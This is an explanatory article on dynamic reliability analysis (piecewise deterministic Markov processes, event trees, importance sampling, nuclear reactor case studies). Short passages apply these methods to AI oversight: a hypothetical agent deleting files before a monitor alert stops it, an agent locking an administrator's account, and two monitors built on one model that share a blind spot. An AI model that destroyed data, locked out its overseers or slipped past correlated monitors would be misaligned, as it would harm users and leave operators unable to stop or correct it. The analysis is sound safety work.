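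The records would need to include incidents that are still open, because leaving them out removes the slowest recoveries. They should also include the cause of each incident and whether it delayed the response. For example, an agent that locks an administrator's account may have disabled the account that staff would use to stop it. If the company uses the same AI model to run the service and to diagnose its faults, one flaw in the model could both start an incident and prolong it.

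A company could collect such records faster than a nuclear plant, since minor incidents are more common and it can time practice rollbacks. However, drills usually begin with an alert, so they measure rollback and restoration but provide little data on detection.

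## A heated tank: failures that interact with a physical process

In the power plant calculations, the plant's physical state appeared only as a deadline, such as a battery that lasts four hours. Often the physical process also affects how fast parts fail, and failed parts change the process. The standard small example is the heated hold-up tank, which researchers have studied since the 1980s. De Saporta and Zhang used the version below in *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (2012) to work out when an operator should repair the tank.

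Liquid enters the tank through two pumps and leaves through a valve, and a heater warms it. Each pump can raise the level by 1.5 meters per hour, and the open valve lowers it at the same rate. At the start, pump 1 is running, pump 2 is off, the valve is open, the level is 7 meters and the temperature is 31°C. Inflow equals outflow and the cool incoming liquid offsets the heater's warming, so the level and temperature stay constant until a part fails.

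A pump or valve that fails sticks on or off permanently. If the level drops to 6 meters, a controller turns both pumps on and closes the valve. If it rises to 8 meters, the controller turns both pumps off and opens the valve. In most earlier versions the controller never failed, but here it works with probability 0.8 each time it has to act, and after one failure it never works again. The run ends in an accident if the tank dries out (below 4 meters), overflows (above 10 meters) or overheats (100°C).

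Two equations describe the level h and the temperature T:

dh/dt = 1.5 × (pumps running − valve open)

dT/dt = [1.5 × pumps running × (15 − T) + 23.9] / h

"Valve open" is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is not, the incoming liquid is at 15°C, and 23.9 represents the heater. At 20°C, pump 1 lasts 438 hours on average, pump 2 lasts 350 and the valve lasts 640. Compared with their rates at 20°C, all three fail 1.5 times as fast at the starting temperature, 20 times as fast at 0°C and 80 times as fast at 100°C.

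### Same failures, different accidents

The same two failures, pump 1 sticking off and the controller failing, can make the tank dry out or overflow, depending on when the controller fails. If it fails when the level reaches 6 meters, pump 2 never starts, the valve stays open and the tank dries out. If it works at 6 meters and fails later at 8 meters, pump 2 keeps running with the valve closed and the tank overflows.

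A further failure can make the tank safer. In one of de Saporta and Zhang's simulated runs, pump 1 became stuck off after 12.94 hours. The level moved back and forth between 6 and 8 meters, and each time it reached a limit, the controller had a 0.2 chance of failing. At 17.38 hours, pump 2 became stuck on. When the level next reached 8 meters, the controller opened the valve, inflow matched outflow again, and the level stayed constant for the next 133 hours. With only pump 1 broken, the tank would have lasted about seven hours on average.

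A fault tree built only from AND and OR gates cannot represent this, because in such a tree an extra failure never makes the top event less likely. A priority-AND gate could distinguish some of the orders in which components fail, but it has no input for the liquid level when the controller failed.

### Probabilistic dynamics

Probabilistic dynamics describes such a system with a discrete state i, which records what each part is doing, and a set of physical quantities x, here the level and the temperature. While the parts stay in state i, x follows the equation dx/dt = fᵢ(x). The parts move from state i to state j at a rate λᵢⱼ(x) that depends on x.

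Mathematicians call this a piecewise deterministic Markov process, or PDMP, a class that Mark Davis introduced in 1984. Between jumps, x changes deterministically, and what happens next depends only on the present i and x. To define a PDMP, an analyst specifies the equations between jumps, the rate of random jumps, and the probabilities of where each jump leads. Besides the random jumps, a jump happens immediately when x reaches a boundary, such as a level of 6 meters.

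Let λ(x) be the total rate of random jumps, and let t* be the time at which x will reach a boundary if nothing happens first. The probability that no jump has happened by time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x(s)) ds) for t < t*, and 0 from t* onward.

This is the constant-rate formula e^(−λt) with the rate added up along the path that x follows. For example, suppose the valve sticks shut, the level rises to 8 meters and the controller turns pump 1 off. With no inflow, the liquid warms by 23.9/8 ≈ 3°C per hour and reaches 100°C after 23 hours. The probability that both pumps still work at that point is 0.10 if their failure rates rise with the temperature, compared with 0.84 if the rates stay at their 31°C values.

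This also changes which accident is more likely. Sticking off has no effect on a pump that is already off, but a pump that sticks on makes the tank overflow within 80 minutes. If a failing pump is equally likely to stick either way, the tank overflows in 57% of cases and overheats in 43%. With the failure rates fixed at their 31°C values, those figures would be 8% and 92%. In one of de Saporta and Zhang's runs, for example, the valve stuck shut after 1.71 hours and pump 2 stuck on at 18.22 hours, when the liquid was at about 78°C and the pumps' failure rates were 23 times those at 20°C.

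The physical quantities can include clocks. Bouissou had to approximate the one-hour batteries with two random steps, but a PDMP would model them exactly by including the remaining charge in x and jumping when it reaches zero. A part's age can be another clock, so its failure rate doesn't have to be constant.

### The equation for the probability of each state

An analyst can also calculate how probability spreads over all possible states. Realpe-Gomez, Galla and McKane (2012), in *Demographic noise and piecewise deterministic Markov processes*, derive the equation for an ecosystem in a dry climate. The number of plants changes in whole steps, while the amount of water varies continuously. Plants multiply faster in wetter soil, and more plants take up more water. With a single physical quantity x, the equation is

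∂pᵢ(x,t)/∂t = −∂/∂x [fᵢ(x) pᵢ(x,t)] + Σⱼ [λⱼᵢ(x) pⱼ(x,t) − λᵢⱼ(x) pᵢ(x,t)],

where pᵢ(x,t) is the probability density of being in state i at x at time t, and the sum covers every other state j.

For a million identical tanks, the left side is how quickly the number of tanks in state i with a level near x is changing. The first term on the right is the net rate at which tanks enter that range because their levels drift. The sum is the rate at which tanks enter state i because a part fails or switches, minus the rate at which they leave it. If x never changes, the drift term disappears and the equation describes an ordinary Markov chain.

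The equation follows from what can happen in a very short time Δt. Either there is no jump and x moves by fᵢ(x)Δt, which has probability 1 − Δt × (total rate), or there is one jump. The probability of two jumps is proportional to Δt², so it drops out of the equation as Δt approaches zero.

This version leaves out the jumps at boundaries. Goudenège (2018), in *Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary*, adds a term that counts how often the process reaches each part of the boundary and moves the corresponding probability to where the jump leads. To solve the equation, he divides the range of x into cells and calculates how much probability moves between them in each time step. He proves that the equation has at most one solution and that the numerical scheme has a solution, but not that the scheme approaches the true solution as the cells shrink.

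This is feasible for the tank. The parts and the controller have 128 combinations of states, and the tank can reach 74 of them from its starting point. Dividing level and temperature into 100 ranges each gives 740,000 cells. For a system with 15 parts that can each be active, inactive or broken, the same division would give 3¹⁵ × 10,000 cells, or about 143 billion.

### Growing a dynamic event tree

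A dynamic event tree avoids the grid by simulating individual sequences. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start the simulator from an initiating event.
2. Run it until something uncertain happens, such as a demand on a safeguard.
3. Save the state, create one branch for each possible outcome, and multiply the probability so far by the probability of that outcome.
4. Drop any branch whose probability is below a chosen cutoff.
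5. Continue each remaining branch from its saved state until it ends in an accident or reaches the end of the mission.

Suppose pump 1 sticks off at time zero and, to keep the tree small, no other pump or valve fails. The level falls at 1.5 meters per hour and reaches 6 meters after 40 minutes. The simulator stops there, because the controller has to act. If the controller fails, which has probability 0.2, the level keeps falling and the tank is dry at two hours. If it works, the level rises and reaches 8 meters at two hours, where the tree branches again.

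| Time of demand | Level | If the controller fails | Probability of this accident | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h 40 min | 6 m | Dry-out at 2 h 00 min | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 h 00 min | 8 m | Overflow at 3 h 20 min | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| 3 h 20 min | 6 m | Dry-out at 4 h 40 min | 0.128 | 0.512 |
| 4 h 40 min | 8 m | Overflow at 6 h 00 min | 0.102 | 0.410 |

In a static event tree, the analyst would have to write down this alternation of demands in advance. Here the simulator generates it, and would produce a different tree if the pumps were stronger or the limits further apart. The simulator also tracks the temperature. After many cycles the liquid would settle into a range of about 45 to 49°C, where parts fail roughly two to three times as fast as at the start. The failure of pump 1 therefore makes the next failure more likely, though the rules for the parts don't directly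 link the two.

With a cutoff of 0.05, the analyst keeps the first seven accidents. Their probabilities add up to 0.46 for dry-out and 0.33 for overflow. The dropped branches total 0.21, so the true probability of a dry-out is between 0.46 and 0.67. The exact figure is 0.2/(1 − 0.64) = 0.56. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 keeps 14 accidents and reduces the dropped total to 0.04.

A probability cutoff is safe only if the analyst adds up the probabilities of the branches it removes. A million dropped branches of 10⁻⁹ each total 0.001, which would be 100 times an accident probability of 10⁻⁵. A low-probability branch may also be the only one that leads to a particular accident, and dropping it would leave that accident out of the finished tree.

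Failures that can happen at any moment are harder to include than failures on demand, because the tree has no natural point at which to branch. One solution is to divide the mission into intervals and branch once per interval. If three parts may each fail in one of ten intervals or not at all, the tree has up to 11³ = 1,331 branches. If each part can fail in two ways, by sticking on or sticking off, the tree has up to 21³ = 9,261 branches.

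Ten intervals would be too few for the tank. Over 1,000 hours, each would last 100 hours, while the level can rise from 7 meters to an overflow in two hours. One-hour intervals would give about a billion combinations of failure times for three parts, even before counting the two ways each part can stick. Accidents and the cutoff would end many of these branches early, but the tree would still take a lot of computation.

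### Random sampling

Random sampling needs no intervals. The program draws the time of the next failure from the formula above and follows the equations until that time or until x reaches a boundary, whichever comes first. It then draws the outcome of the jump and repeats.

De Saporta and Zhang simulated 100,000 runs of up to 1,000 hours without repair. The tank overflowed in 54.55% of them, dried out in 16.65% and overheated in 9.13%. Overflow is probably so common partly because two of the failures that can disturb a normally running tank raise the level (pump 2 sticking on and the valve sticking shut), while only one lowers it (pump 1 sticking off). These percentages are accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, so plain sampling is enough for this tank.

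They also used the model to choose a repair date, which their method recalculates after each failure from the level, the temperature and the state of the parts. In the run with the stuck valve, the method set the repair at 18.8 hours, about 45 minutes before the tank would have overflowed. With repairs scheduled this way, the share of runs that ended in an accident fell from 80.33% to 0.02%. This result assumes that the operator knows the exact state of the tank whenever a part fails and can replace all the failed parts immediately. In the run with the stuck valve, a repair that took an hour would have finished after the tank overflowed.

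As with fault trees, plain sampling becomes impractical when accidents are rare. For a physical system, each run also takes a lot of computing time because the program has to solve the equations.

### A heated room and importance sampling

*On the optimal importance process for piecewise deterministic Markov process* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2017) tests importance sampling on a room with three heaters. The outside temperature is −1.5 degrees. One heater starts when the room cools to 0.5 degrees and stops at 5.5, and the others are backups. A heater has a 1% chance of failing each time it has to start. It also fails at random at a rate of about 0.0022 to 0.0029 per unit of time, depending on the temperature. Repair takes 5 units on average. The accident occurs if the room falls below zero within 100 units of time.

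The room may not freeze after all three heaters fail, because a repair may finish first. If the last heater fails when the room is at 0.5 degrees, the room reaches zero after 2.9 time units, and the chance that no repair finishes by then is e^(−0.6 × 2.9) = 0.18. If it fails when the room is at 5.5 degrees, the room takes 15.4 time units to reach zero, and the chance falls to 0.0001. A dynamic fault tree with the loss of the third heater as its top event would count both cases as failures, even though the room is more than a thousand times as likely to freeze in the first.

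Chraibi and colleagues raised the failure rates further as more heaters broke. Failures came 2.5 times as fast as normal with no heater broken, 16 times as fast with one broken and 97 times as fast with two. The researchers also slowed repairs by matching factors. They wanted to produce accidents in which the heaters fail in quick succession, because most real accidents would happen that way.

Chraibi and colleagues estimate that importance sampling was about 7,000 times as efficient as plain sampling. Plain sampling took 10 million runs, or about 61 hours of computing at the reported speed, to put the accident probability between 1.07 and 1.51 in 100,000. Importance sampling narrowed this to between 1.23 and 1.32 with 10,000 runs, which took about 12 minutes, plus 9 minutes to choose the distortion. One million plain runs included only four accidents and gave a 95% interval that missed the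 true value of about 1.29 in 100,000, since its upper end was only 0.79.

The main danger is choosing the wrong distortion. If the simulation strongly favors one route to an accident, another route may never appear in the sample. Both the estimated probability and its estimated error are then too low, and analysts can't detect the problem from the output. In the tank, for example, speeding up only the failures that raise the level could leave dry-outs out of the sample. Chraibi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems simple enough that analysts can identify the types of accident beforehand.

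### A pool of spent nuclear fuel

*Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis for piecewise deterministic Markov process* (Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a pool that cools used fuel from a nuclear reactor. Heat leaves the pool through a line of three connected circuits to an outside source of cold water. Two more lines are on standby, each line has its own emergency diesel generator, and the third line can also draw on another water source. The system has 15 parts, counting the main power supply, and each can break down and be repaired. The accident is a drop in the water level from 19 to 16 meters within 3,600 hours (150 days).

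The pool leaves plenty of time for repair. With the study's figures, working cooling holds the water at 24°C. If cooling stops, the fuel heats the water by about 3.5°C per hour, so it boils after 22 hours. Evaporation then lowers the level by 12 centimeters per hour, so the accident comes about 46 hours after cooling stopped. (The printed equation for evaporation also divides by the water's heat capacity. This must be a slip, because the pool would then take more than 11 years to lose 3 meters.)

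The model doesn't replace water that evaporates. If an earlier outage lowered the pool to 17 meters, the next one would leave only 28 hours for repair, even if every part had been working again in between. The water level therefore carries information about the earlier outage that a list of working and broken parts would miss.

Chennetier and colleagues chose the distortion using minimal path sets, an idea from static fault trees. Each set is a group of parts that can keep the pool cool by itself, but only if all of them work. In the version that worked best, the simulation speeds up failures as breakdowns affect more of these sets. This use of the static analysis guides the simulation toward accidents, and the simulation still determines whether repairs come in time.

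| System | Method | Runs | Accident probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with three heaters | Plain sampling | 10,000,000 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07–1.51 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Room with three heaters | Importance sampling | 10,000 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.23–1.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fuel pool | Plain sampling | 10,000,000 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.51–2.03 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fuel pool | Importance sampling with path sets | 10,000 | 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.96–2.03 × 10⁻⁵ |
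| Fuel pool, more reliable parts | Importance sampling with path sets | 10,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6–4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The narrow intervals may not be reliable. A version guided by minimal cut sets instead of path sets gave 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ for the same pool, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.90 × 10⁻⁵. This doesn't overlap with the interval from the path-set version, so at least one of the two is too narrow. Chennetier and colleagues acknowledge that the method can understate its error while the distortion is still poorly chosen. They repeated the path-set version 50 times with 1,000 runs each and found its results stable. But they had no plain sample to compare with for the pool with more reliable parts, because one would have needed more than 200 million runs.

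### Copying the promising runs

The interacting particle method resembles the importance splitting that Budde and colleagues used for fault trees. It simulates a batch of runs for a short period, copies those that seem close to an accident, drops the others, and repeats this until the end of the mission.

Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2019), in *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes*, found that the method works badly when parts are reliable. In one example, a dam has two valves that each stick shut at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time. If both valves are working, there is about a 98% chance that nothing random happens to them in the next 10 units. A PDMP is deterministic between jumps, so nearly all copies of a run then follow the same path, and copying achieves little.

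Their improved version calculates the path without random events once, then forces the copies to depart from it and uses weights to correct for this. For a room with two heaters, the standard method's estimates had 3.7 times the variance of plain sampling with the same number of runs. The improved version's variance was 2.7 times lower than that of plain sampling, but it took 2.7 times as long, so it saved no time. For the dam, even the improved version had a higher variance than plain sampling and took almost 12 times as long. Chraibi and colleagues guessed the rule for choosing promising runs in the dam example and didn't tune it, so a better rule might help.

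On this evidence, plain sampling is sensible when accidents are common, and importance sampling is worth the extra effort when they are rare and analysts understand what leads to them. A dynamic event tree is most useful when most of the uncertainty is in a few demands with known probabilities. It simulates each sequence only once, however unlikely, and the total probability of the sequences it drops bounds the error.

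### What the simulation has to get right

All these methods assume that the simulator is correct, so their intervals don't account for any error in it. If the fuel gave off 20% more heat than the simulator assumed, there would be 38 hours for repair instead of 46. If outages last 10 hours on average and end at a constant rate, the chance that one lasts long enough to cause the accident would rise from 1.0% to 2.2%. The best interval for the pool extends only about 2% either side of the estimate.

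The state also has to be small enough to save and complete enough to predict what comes next. The level, the temperature and the condition of the parts are enough for the tank. If the simulator didn't save the temperature, a branch restarted from a saved state would use the wrong failure rates.

Finally, the analyst has to know where the process can branch and how likely each branch is. De Saporta and Zhang chose the 20% probability that their controller fails on demand, and changing it would change every entry in the tree above. The tank also has a complete list of things that can go wrong, which few real systems have.

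Parts of an AI incident could meet these requirements. Suppose an agent deletes 50 files per minute from a folder of 1,000. When 100 files are gone, a monitor raises an alert with probability 0.8, and a person then stops the agent after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 minutes. The number of deleted files corresponds to the level in the tank, and the alert is a demand at a threshold. Deleting the remaining 900 files takes 18 minutes, so the agent deletes the whole folder with probability 0.2 + 0.8e^(−1.8) = 0.33. This calculation assumes that the agent carries on at the same speed until someone stops it. If it might read the alert and stop, or switch to a faster command, the analyst would need a simulator of the agent's decisions, and there are no equations for these decisions like those for level and temperature.

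## Reactor cooling: does a dynamic model change the conclusion?

The simulations of the tank and the fuel pool took far more work than a static tree would have, and that work is worthwhile only if it changes someone's conclusion. The BWRX-300, a small GE Hitachi reactor with an electrical output of about 300 megawatts, is a test case because several groups have analyzed its emergency cooling, some with static methods and some with dynamic ones.

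Isolation condensers cool the reactor. In each of three loops, steam rises from the reactor to heat exchangers in a pool of water, condenses, and runs back down. This natural circulation needs no pump. Opening either of two valves starts a loop, and one loop can remove all the heat the reactor gives off after shutdown.

Trundle, Galushin and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Assessment of Passive Isolation Condenser System of the BWRX-300*, used static trees. They estimated the probability that the condensers fail when needed at 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ with three loops available and 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ with two. They estimated the frequency of core damage from all causes inside the plant at 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

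### A dynamic fault tree of the condensers

At a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Akmali, Plana and Sher, in *Evolving PSA Methodologies*, presented a dynamic fault tree of the same system. It covers a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break lets water escape from the reactor, and runs from the reactor's first start until 24 hours after the break. They began with a static tree and added:

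- valves that may fail to open when the accident happens;
- shared causes that disable the same part in several loops;
- valve ruptures, which can happen only after the accident;
- higher failure rates for pipes and heat exchangers after the accident.

The break is a basic event that triggers the other changes. The full tree has 154 basic events, 93 static gates and 39 dynamic gates.

Some failure rates also depend on temperature and pressure. For a heat exchanger with a normal rate λ, the adjusted rate is

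λ′ = λ × (1 + k_T × ΔT/T + k_P × ΔP/P),

where T and P are the normal temperature and pressure, ΔT and ΔP are the deviations from them, and k_T and k_P say how sensitive the part is. If both sensitivities were 1, deviations of 10% in temperature and 20% in pressure would raise the rate by 30%. Short peaks matter little over a whole day. A rate ten times the normal one for ten minutes adds as much risk as 90 minutes of normal operation, or about 6% of the 24-hour total.

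Akmali and colleagues plot how likely the condensers are to be fully working after the accident. The curve dips and then rises, which they interpret as the system recovering. But the calculation assumes that everything works at the start of each 0.15-minute interval, so it ignores a loop that broke in the first minute and would still be broken. The rise therefore means only that new failures become less likely as temperature and pressure settle.

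The study estimates the frequency of core damage at about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year, compared with 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ in the static analysis. It concludes in its abstract that dynamic factors raise the frequency significantly, but in its discussion that they lower it. Comparing the two numbers can't show which conclusion is right, because the dynamic estimate covers only losses of coolant, while the static one also includes other starting events, which contribute most of its total.

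It would be fairer to compare only what happens after a loss of coolant. The study assumes 4.21 × 10⁻⁴ such accidents per year, so its result implies that each has a 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ probability (about 1 in 21,000) of leading to core damage. That is higher than either of Trundle and colleagues' static figures for the condensers, which would fit the abstract. But this probability also includes failures to isolate the leak or shut the reactor down, so the condensers may not be the reason it is higher.

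Akmali and colleagues added all their features at once, so we can't tell from the result which one mattered. Several of these features don't need a dynamic tree. Trundle and colleagues' static trees include shared causes, and a static tree can also include a valve that fails to open or a higher failure rate over a 24-hour mission. The dynamic tree is needed to model the change from one set of failure modes and rates to another at a time nobody knows in advance.

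### The same accident with both methods

*Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Passive Safety Systems for LOCA Analysis* (2025), a study from Ontario Tech University, applies static and dynamic methods to the same accident in the same reactor. The dynamic part uses a billion runs of EMRALD, an Idaho National Laboratory program that simulates random histories of a system. Each run covers up to a year.

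| Cause of core damage | Static trees, per year | Simulation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Condensers fail | 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁸ (18 cases) |
| Leak isolation fails | 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No cases |
| Reactor shutdown fails | 3.04 × 10⁻¹³ | No cases |

Chance is a simpler explanation for the lower condenser figure than the one the study gives, which is that the simulation treats timing better. With 18 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the static figure lies well inside it. It would take about 8 billion runs to distinguish a real gap of this size from chance.

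There is also little reason to expect the dynamic and static results to differ, because the simulation included no physical model of the reactor and used fixed failure probabilities in much the same logic as the static trees. The average time to core damage was 212 days, which is weak evidence about how an accident unfolds, since accidents spread evenly over a year would average about 182 days.

To save effort, the study included only two of the three loops, and this choice matters much more than the choice between a static and a dynamic model. In Trundle and colleagues' static analysis, going from three loops to two raises the condensers' failure probability by a factor of 180. In 3 of the 18 simulated accidents, both loops were out of service for testing or maintenance at once. If the plant's rules forbade that, the estimate would fall by a sixth, which is about the size of the gap between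 the two methods. A dynamic model could easily include such a rule, but this one treated the loops as independent.

The billion runs took 29 hours. The study recommends 10¹⁵ runs to capture the rarest accidents, which would take about 3,300 years on the same computer. Importance sampling, as in the fuel pool study, would be more practical.

### Modeling only the parts that depend on one another

Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory, or D2T2, is a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps the ordinary fault trees and event trees and builds small dynamic models only for events that affect one another. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, set out five steps:

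1. Find the events in the fault tree that depend on one another and put them into groups.
2. Build a Markov chain or Petri net for each group.
3. Use it to calculate the group's joint probabilities, meaning the probability of every combination of failed and working parts.
4. Convert the fault tree into a binary decision diagram.
5. Put the joint probabilities into the diagram and calculate the result.

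Tolo and Andrews explain joint probabilities with two events, A and B, but give no numbers. We can take numbers from their earlier paper, *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, which describes a chemical reaction vessel whose main cooling system has two pumps that share the work. Each fails at a rate of 0.00002 per hour, but if one is down, the other carries the full load and fails at 0.005 per hour. Repair takes 24 hours on average for one pump and 48 for both.

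A means "pump 1 is down" and B means "pump 2 is down". In the long run, the Markov chain enters each state as often as it leaves it. The system enters the state "only pump 1 down" at 0.00002 per hour and leaves it at 0.0467 per hour (0.0417 for repair plus 0.005 for a second failure). The probability of this state is therefore about 0.00002/0.0467 = 0.00043, and "only pump 2 down" has the same probability. Applying the same balance to the state with both pumps down completes the table.

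| | Pump 2 down | Pump 2 working |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 down | 0.000206 | 0.000428 |
| Pump 1 working | 0.000428 | 0.998938 |

The first row sums to 0.000634, the overall probability that pump 1 is down. Dividing the probability that both pumps are down, 0.000206, by this total gives the probability that pump 2 is down when pump 1 is, about 0.32.

A static tree that treated the pumps as independent and used their normal failure rate would give a probability of 0.00048² = 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for losing both, which is about 890 times too low. An analyst who knew about the extra load and cautiously used the full-load rate for both pumps would get 0.0115, which is 56 times too high.

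Each path through the decision diagram to a system failure is a list of failed and working parts. Its probability is

q(path) = q(independent events) × q(group 1) × q(group 2) × …

Suppose the main cooling fails if its water tank fails or if both pumps fail. In the first path, the tank fails, with probability 0.000024. In the second, the tank works but both pumps fail, with probability 0.999976 × 0.000206. The total probability of failure is 0.00023.

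Basgöze and colleagues' method, by contrast, requires independent subtrees. If two dependent events are far apart in the tree, the smallest subtree that contains both may be the entire tree. D2T2 needs a Markov chain for only those two events, wherever they are.

The 2025 version extends the method to dependent branches of a tree and to separate trees that share a part. For shared parts, the analyst assumes a state for the part, calculates each tree's failure probability given that state, multiplies these together, and then averages over the possible states. (The printed formula leaves out the weights for this average, and without them the probabilities could add up to more than 1.)

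The same calculation would apply to two AI monitors built on the same model. Suppose 1% of an agent's harmful actions are of a kind the model can't recognize, so both monitors miss them. Each monitor independently misses 2% of the rest. The probability that both miss a harmful action is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02² = 0.0104. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.0298, and squaring that would give 0.0009, which is about 12 times too low.

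*D2T2 Analysis of a Loss of Main Feed Water Accident* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) applies the method to a larger case, a boiling water reactor that loses its normal water supply. Tolo and Andrews report that the method predicts reliability better than ordinary trees, agrees closely with fully dynamic models, and remains practical to compute.

### An unknown amount of caution

Tolo and Andrews argue that the cautious assumptions in static models leave a result with an "unknown level of conservatism". The owner pays for unnecessary equipment if the result is too cautious, and overestimates the plant's safety if it isn't cautious enough. The pump example supports their argument because one plausible static calculation gives a result that is too high, another gives one that is too low, and the size of the error can't be determined from either.

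In *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kee and Cheng argue more broadly that static fault-tree logic is increasingly hard to reconcile with how plants now operate and how regulators oversee them.

Galushin, Trundle and colleagues (2026) defend the static event tree in *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*. They acknowledge that passive cooling changes over time, but argue that analysts can simulate the physics separately and put the resulting probability into a static tree.

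Trundle and colleagues had done this for natural circulation. They simulated a reactor trip 130 times with varying thermal properties of the fuel. The peak pressure averaged 7.8 megapascals, far below the limit of 15.45, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The calculated failure probability was effectively zero, so they assigned 10⁻⁷ by judgment.

This works well when one simulated scenario can represent many, but less well when a valve failing halfway through an accident changes the physics, because each such case then needs its own simulation. Trundle and colleagues simulated only a simple reactor trip with one loop running, and they say a full assessment would need to cover every starting event.

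### What dynamic analysis costs

Software is not the main obstacle to dynamic modeling. Wiltbank and Palmer's *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry* reviews tools that the industry can use to build dynamic event trees, and EMRALD has a web-based interface designed for analysts who are used to static trees.

Computing time can be a problem, since the simulation took 29 hours. D2T2 takes less time, but it has to evaluate the decision diagram path by path, which is slower than the usual method. If the diagram becomes too large, Andrews and Tolo suggest dropping the less important failure combinations but keeping all the dependent events.

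Andrews and Tolo acknowledge that data on dependencies are even scarcer than data on single parts. In their example, the chance of losing both pumps is roughly proportional to the full-load failure rate, but one pump carries the full load alone for only about 7.5 hours a year. At the stated rate, a pair of pumps would produce one full-load failure about every 27 years. A detailed model may therefore only replace a guess about the result with a guess about one of its inputs.

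Regulators also have to be able to check the analysis, which is partly why Andrews and Tolo keep the fault tree. Their own example appears to contain two errors that checking can catch. The paper gives the probability that both pumps are down as 0.00171, eight times the value in the table above. Dividing by half the full-load failure rate, instead of half the repair rate, produces exactly this number. In a later step, a valve's failure probability of 0.05625 seems to have become 0.5625. Correcting the two errors halves the failure probability of the vessel's whole cooling system, from 0.0021 to 0.00105.

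Simulations can introduce errors of their own. In *Probabilistic Methods for Cyclical and Coupled Systems with Changing Failure Rates*, Otani, Christian and colleagues (2022) used EMRALD to simulate a part that fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per day. When the program drew the failure time once, the part lasted 91 days on average. When it drew a new time about once a day, the average fell to less than 12 days.

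Otani and colleagues use this to warn against redrawing failure times carelessly. But with a constant failure rate, replacing the old time with a new one shouldn't change the average, because a part that has survived so far is no more likely to fail than a new one. If the model kept every old failure time alongside the new ones, the average would be about 12 days, so that may be what happened. A reviewer would need to understand both the program and the reactor to catch such an error.

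### When a different number changes the decision

Even a large correction may have no practical effect. In the vessel's cooling system, all the pumps and the backup fan depend on one power supply, which is down with probability 0.001. With the slips corrected, treating the two main pumps as independent understates the probability that both fail by a factor of 890, but it understates the failure probability of the whole system by less than 5%. The power supply accounts for about 95% of the risk whether or not the pumps are treated as independent, so an engineer would improve that first. In the printed version it accounts for only about half, and the engineer might well spend money on the pumps instead.

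For the BWRX-300, the static and simulated results also both support making the valve signals more reliable and limiting the time that loops spend under maintenance. In the two-loop case, Trundle and colleagues attribute 55% of condenser failures to false signals that close valves in both loops, and 42% to a false signal in one loop while the other is under maintenance. Of the 18 simulated accidents, 8 were of the first kind and 7 of the second.

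A number can also matter because it falls on one side of a threshold. The NRC describes a reactor safety strategy that treats events as design-basis accidents if their frequency is between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and puts rarer ones in a separate class. All the core damage estimates for the BWRX-300 are at least 50 times below 10⁻⁵, so replacing one with another wouldn't change the class. Nor would Galushin and colleagues' revision of the static figure from 1.23 to 1.67 × 10⁻⁷, although it is a larger change than the gap between the two methods in the Ontario study. (Galushin and colleagues' slides for the same talk still give the older figure.)

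When an event's frequency is near the threshold, the choice of method could change its class. In the French emergency power benchmark, a fast method that ignored the order in which barriers fail gave a result 3.5 times too high. An error of that size would turn a true frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁶ into an estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and put the event in the wrong class.

Dependence could also change what engineers study. Trundle and colleagues found that making natural circulation 100 times more likely to fail raised the frequency of core damage by only 0.41%, and concluded that it has little effect. But they modeled it as failing independently in each loop, and Galushin and colleagues acknowledge that their newer analysis makes the same assumption. If one physical cause could stop circulation in all three loops with probability 10⁻⁵, the same value as in that test, the condensers' failure probability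 would rise more than 60-fold, from 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵. Natural circulation would then be the main thing to investigate. A static tree can include such a shared cause if someone thinks of it.

A developer using the two AI monitors could face a similar choice. Suppose the developer required that they jointly miss no more than 1 harmful action in 500. They would meet that requirement if their misses were independent, since they would then jointly miss about 1 in 1,100. With the shared blind spot they miss about 1 in 96, so the developer would need a monitor built on a different model.

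## Tasks in stages: phased-mission analysis of an AI agent

The reactor's condensers had one task throughout the accident, but many systems perform several tasks in sequence and need different parts for each. Engineers call such a sequence a phased mission. The conditions for success change from one stage to the next, but a part that fails in one stage stays broken unless someone repairs it.

*Reliability analysis of phased missions* (Esary and Ziehms, 1975) uses the example of a fire at a small chemical factory. To evacuate the building, the fire brigade needs either its large engine or a light truck plus the factory's sprinklers. To contain the fire, it needs the factory's special apparatus for chemical fires, a water supply and one of the two vehicles. If the apparatus is broken, the brigade can still evacuate the building and fails only when it tries to contain the fire.

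A failure like this, which does no harm until a later stage, is called a latent failure. *Simplified Phased-Mission System Analysis for Systems with Independent Component Repairs* (Somani, 1996) gives two examples, landing gear that breaks while an aircraft is cruising and brakes that fail on a freeway, where the driver doesn't need them until the car reaches a city.

### Why stage results don't multiply

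Suppose a system has two independent parts, each with a 0.1 probability of failing in each stage. Stage one needs either part and stage two needs both. The system completes both stages with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, because both parts have to last through both stages. Calculating the stages separately gives 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 for stage one and 0.9² = 0.81 for stage two, and multiplying these gives 0.80, which is too high.

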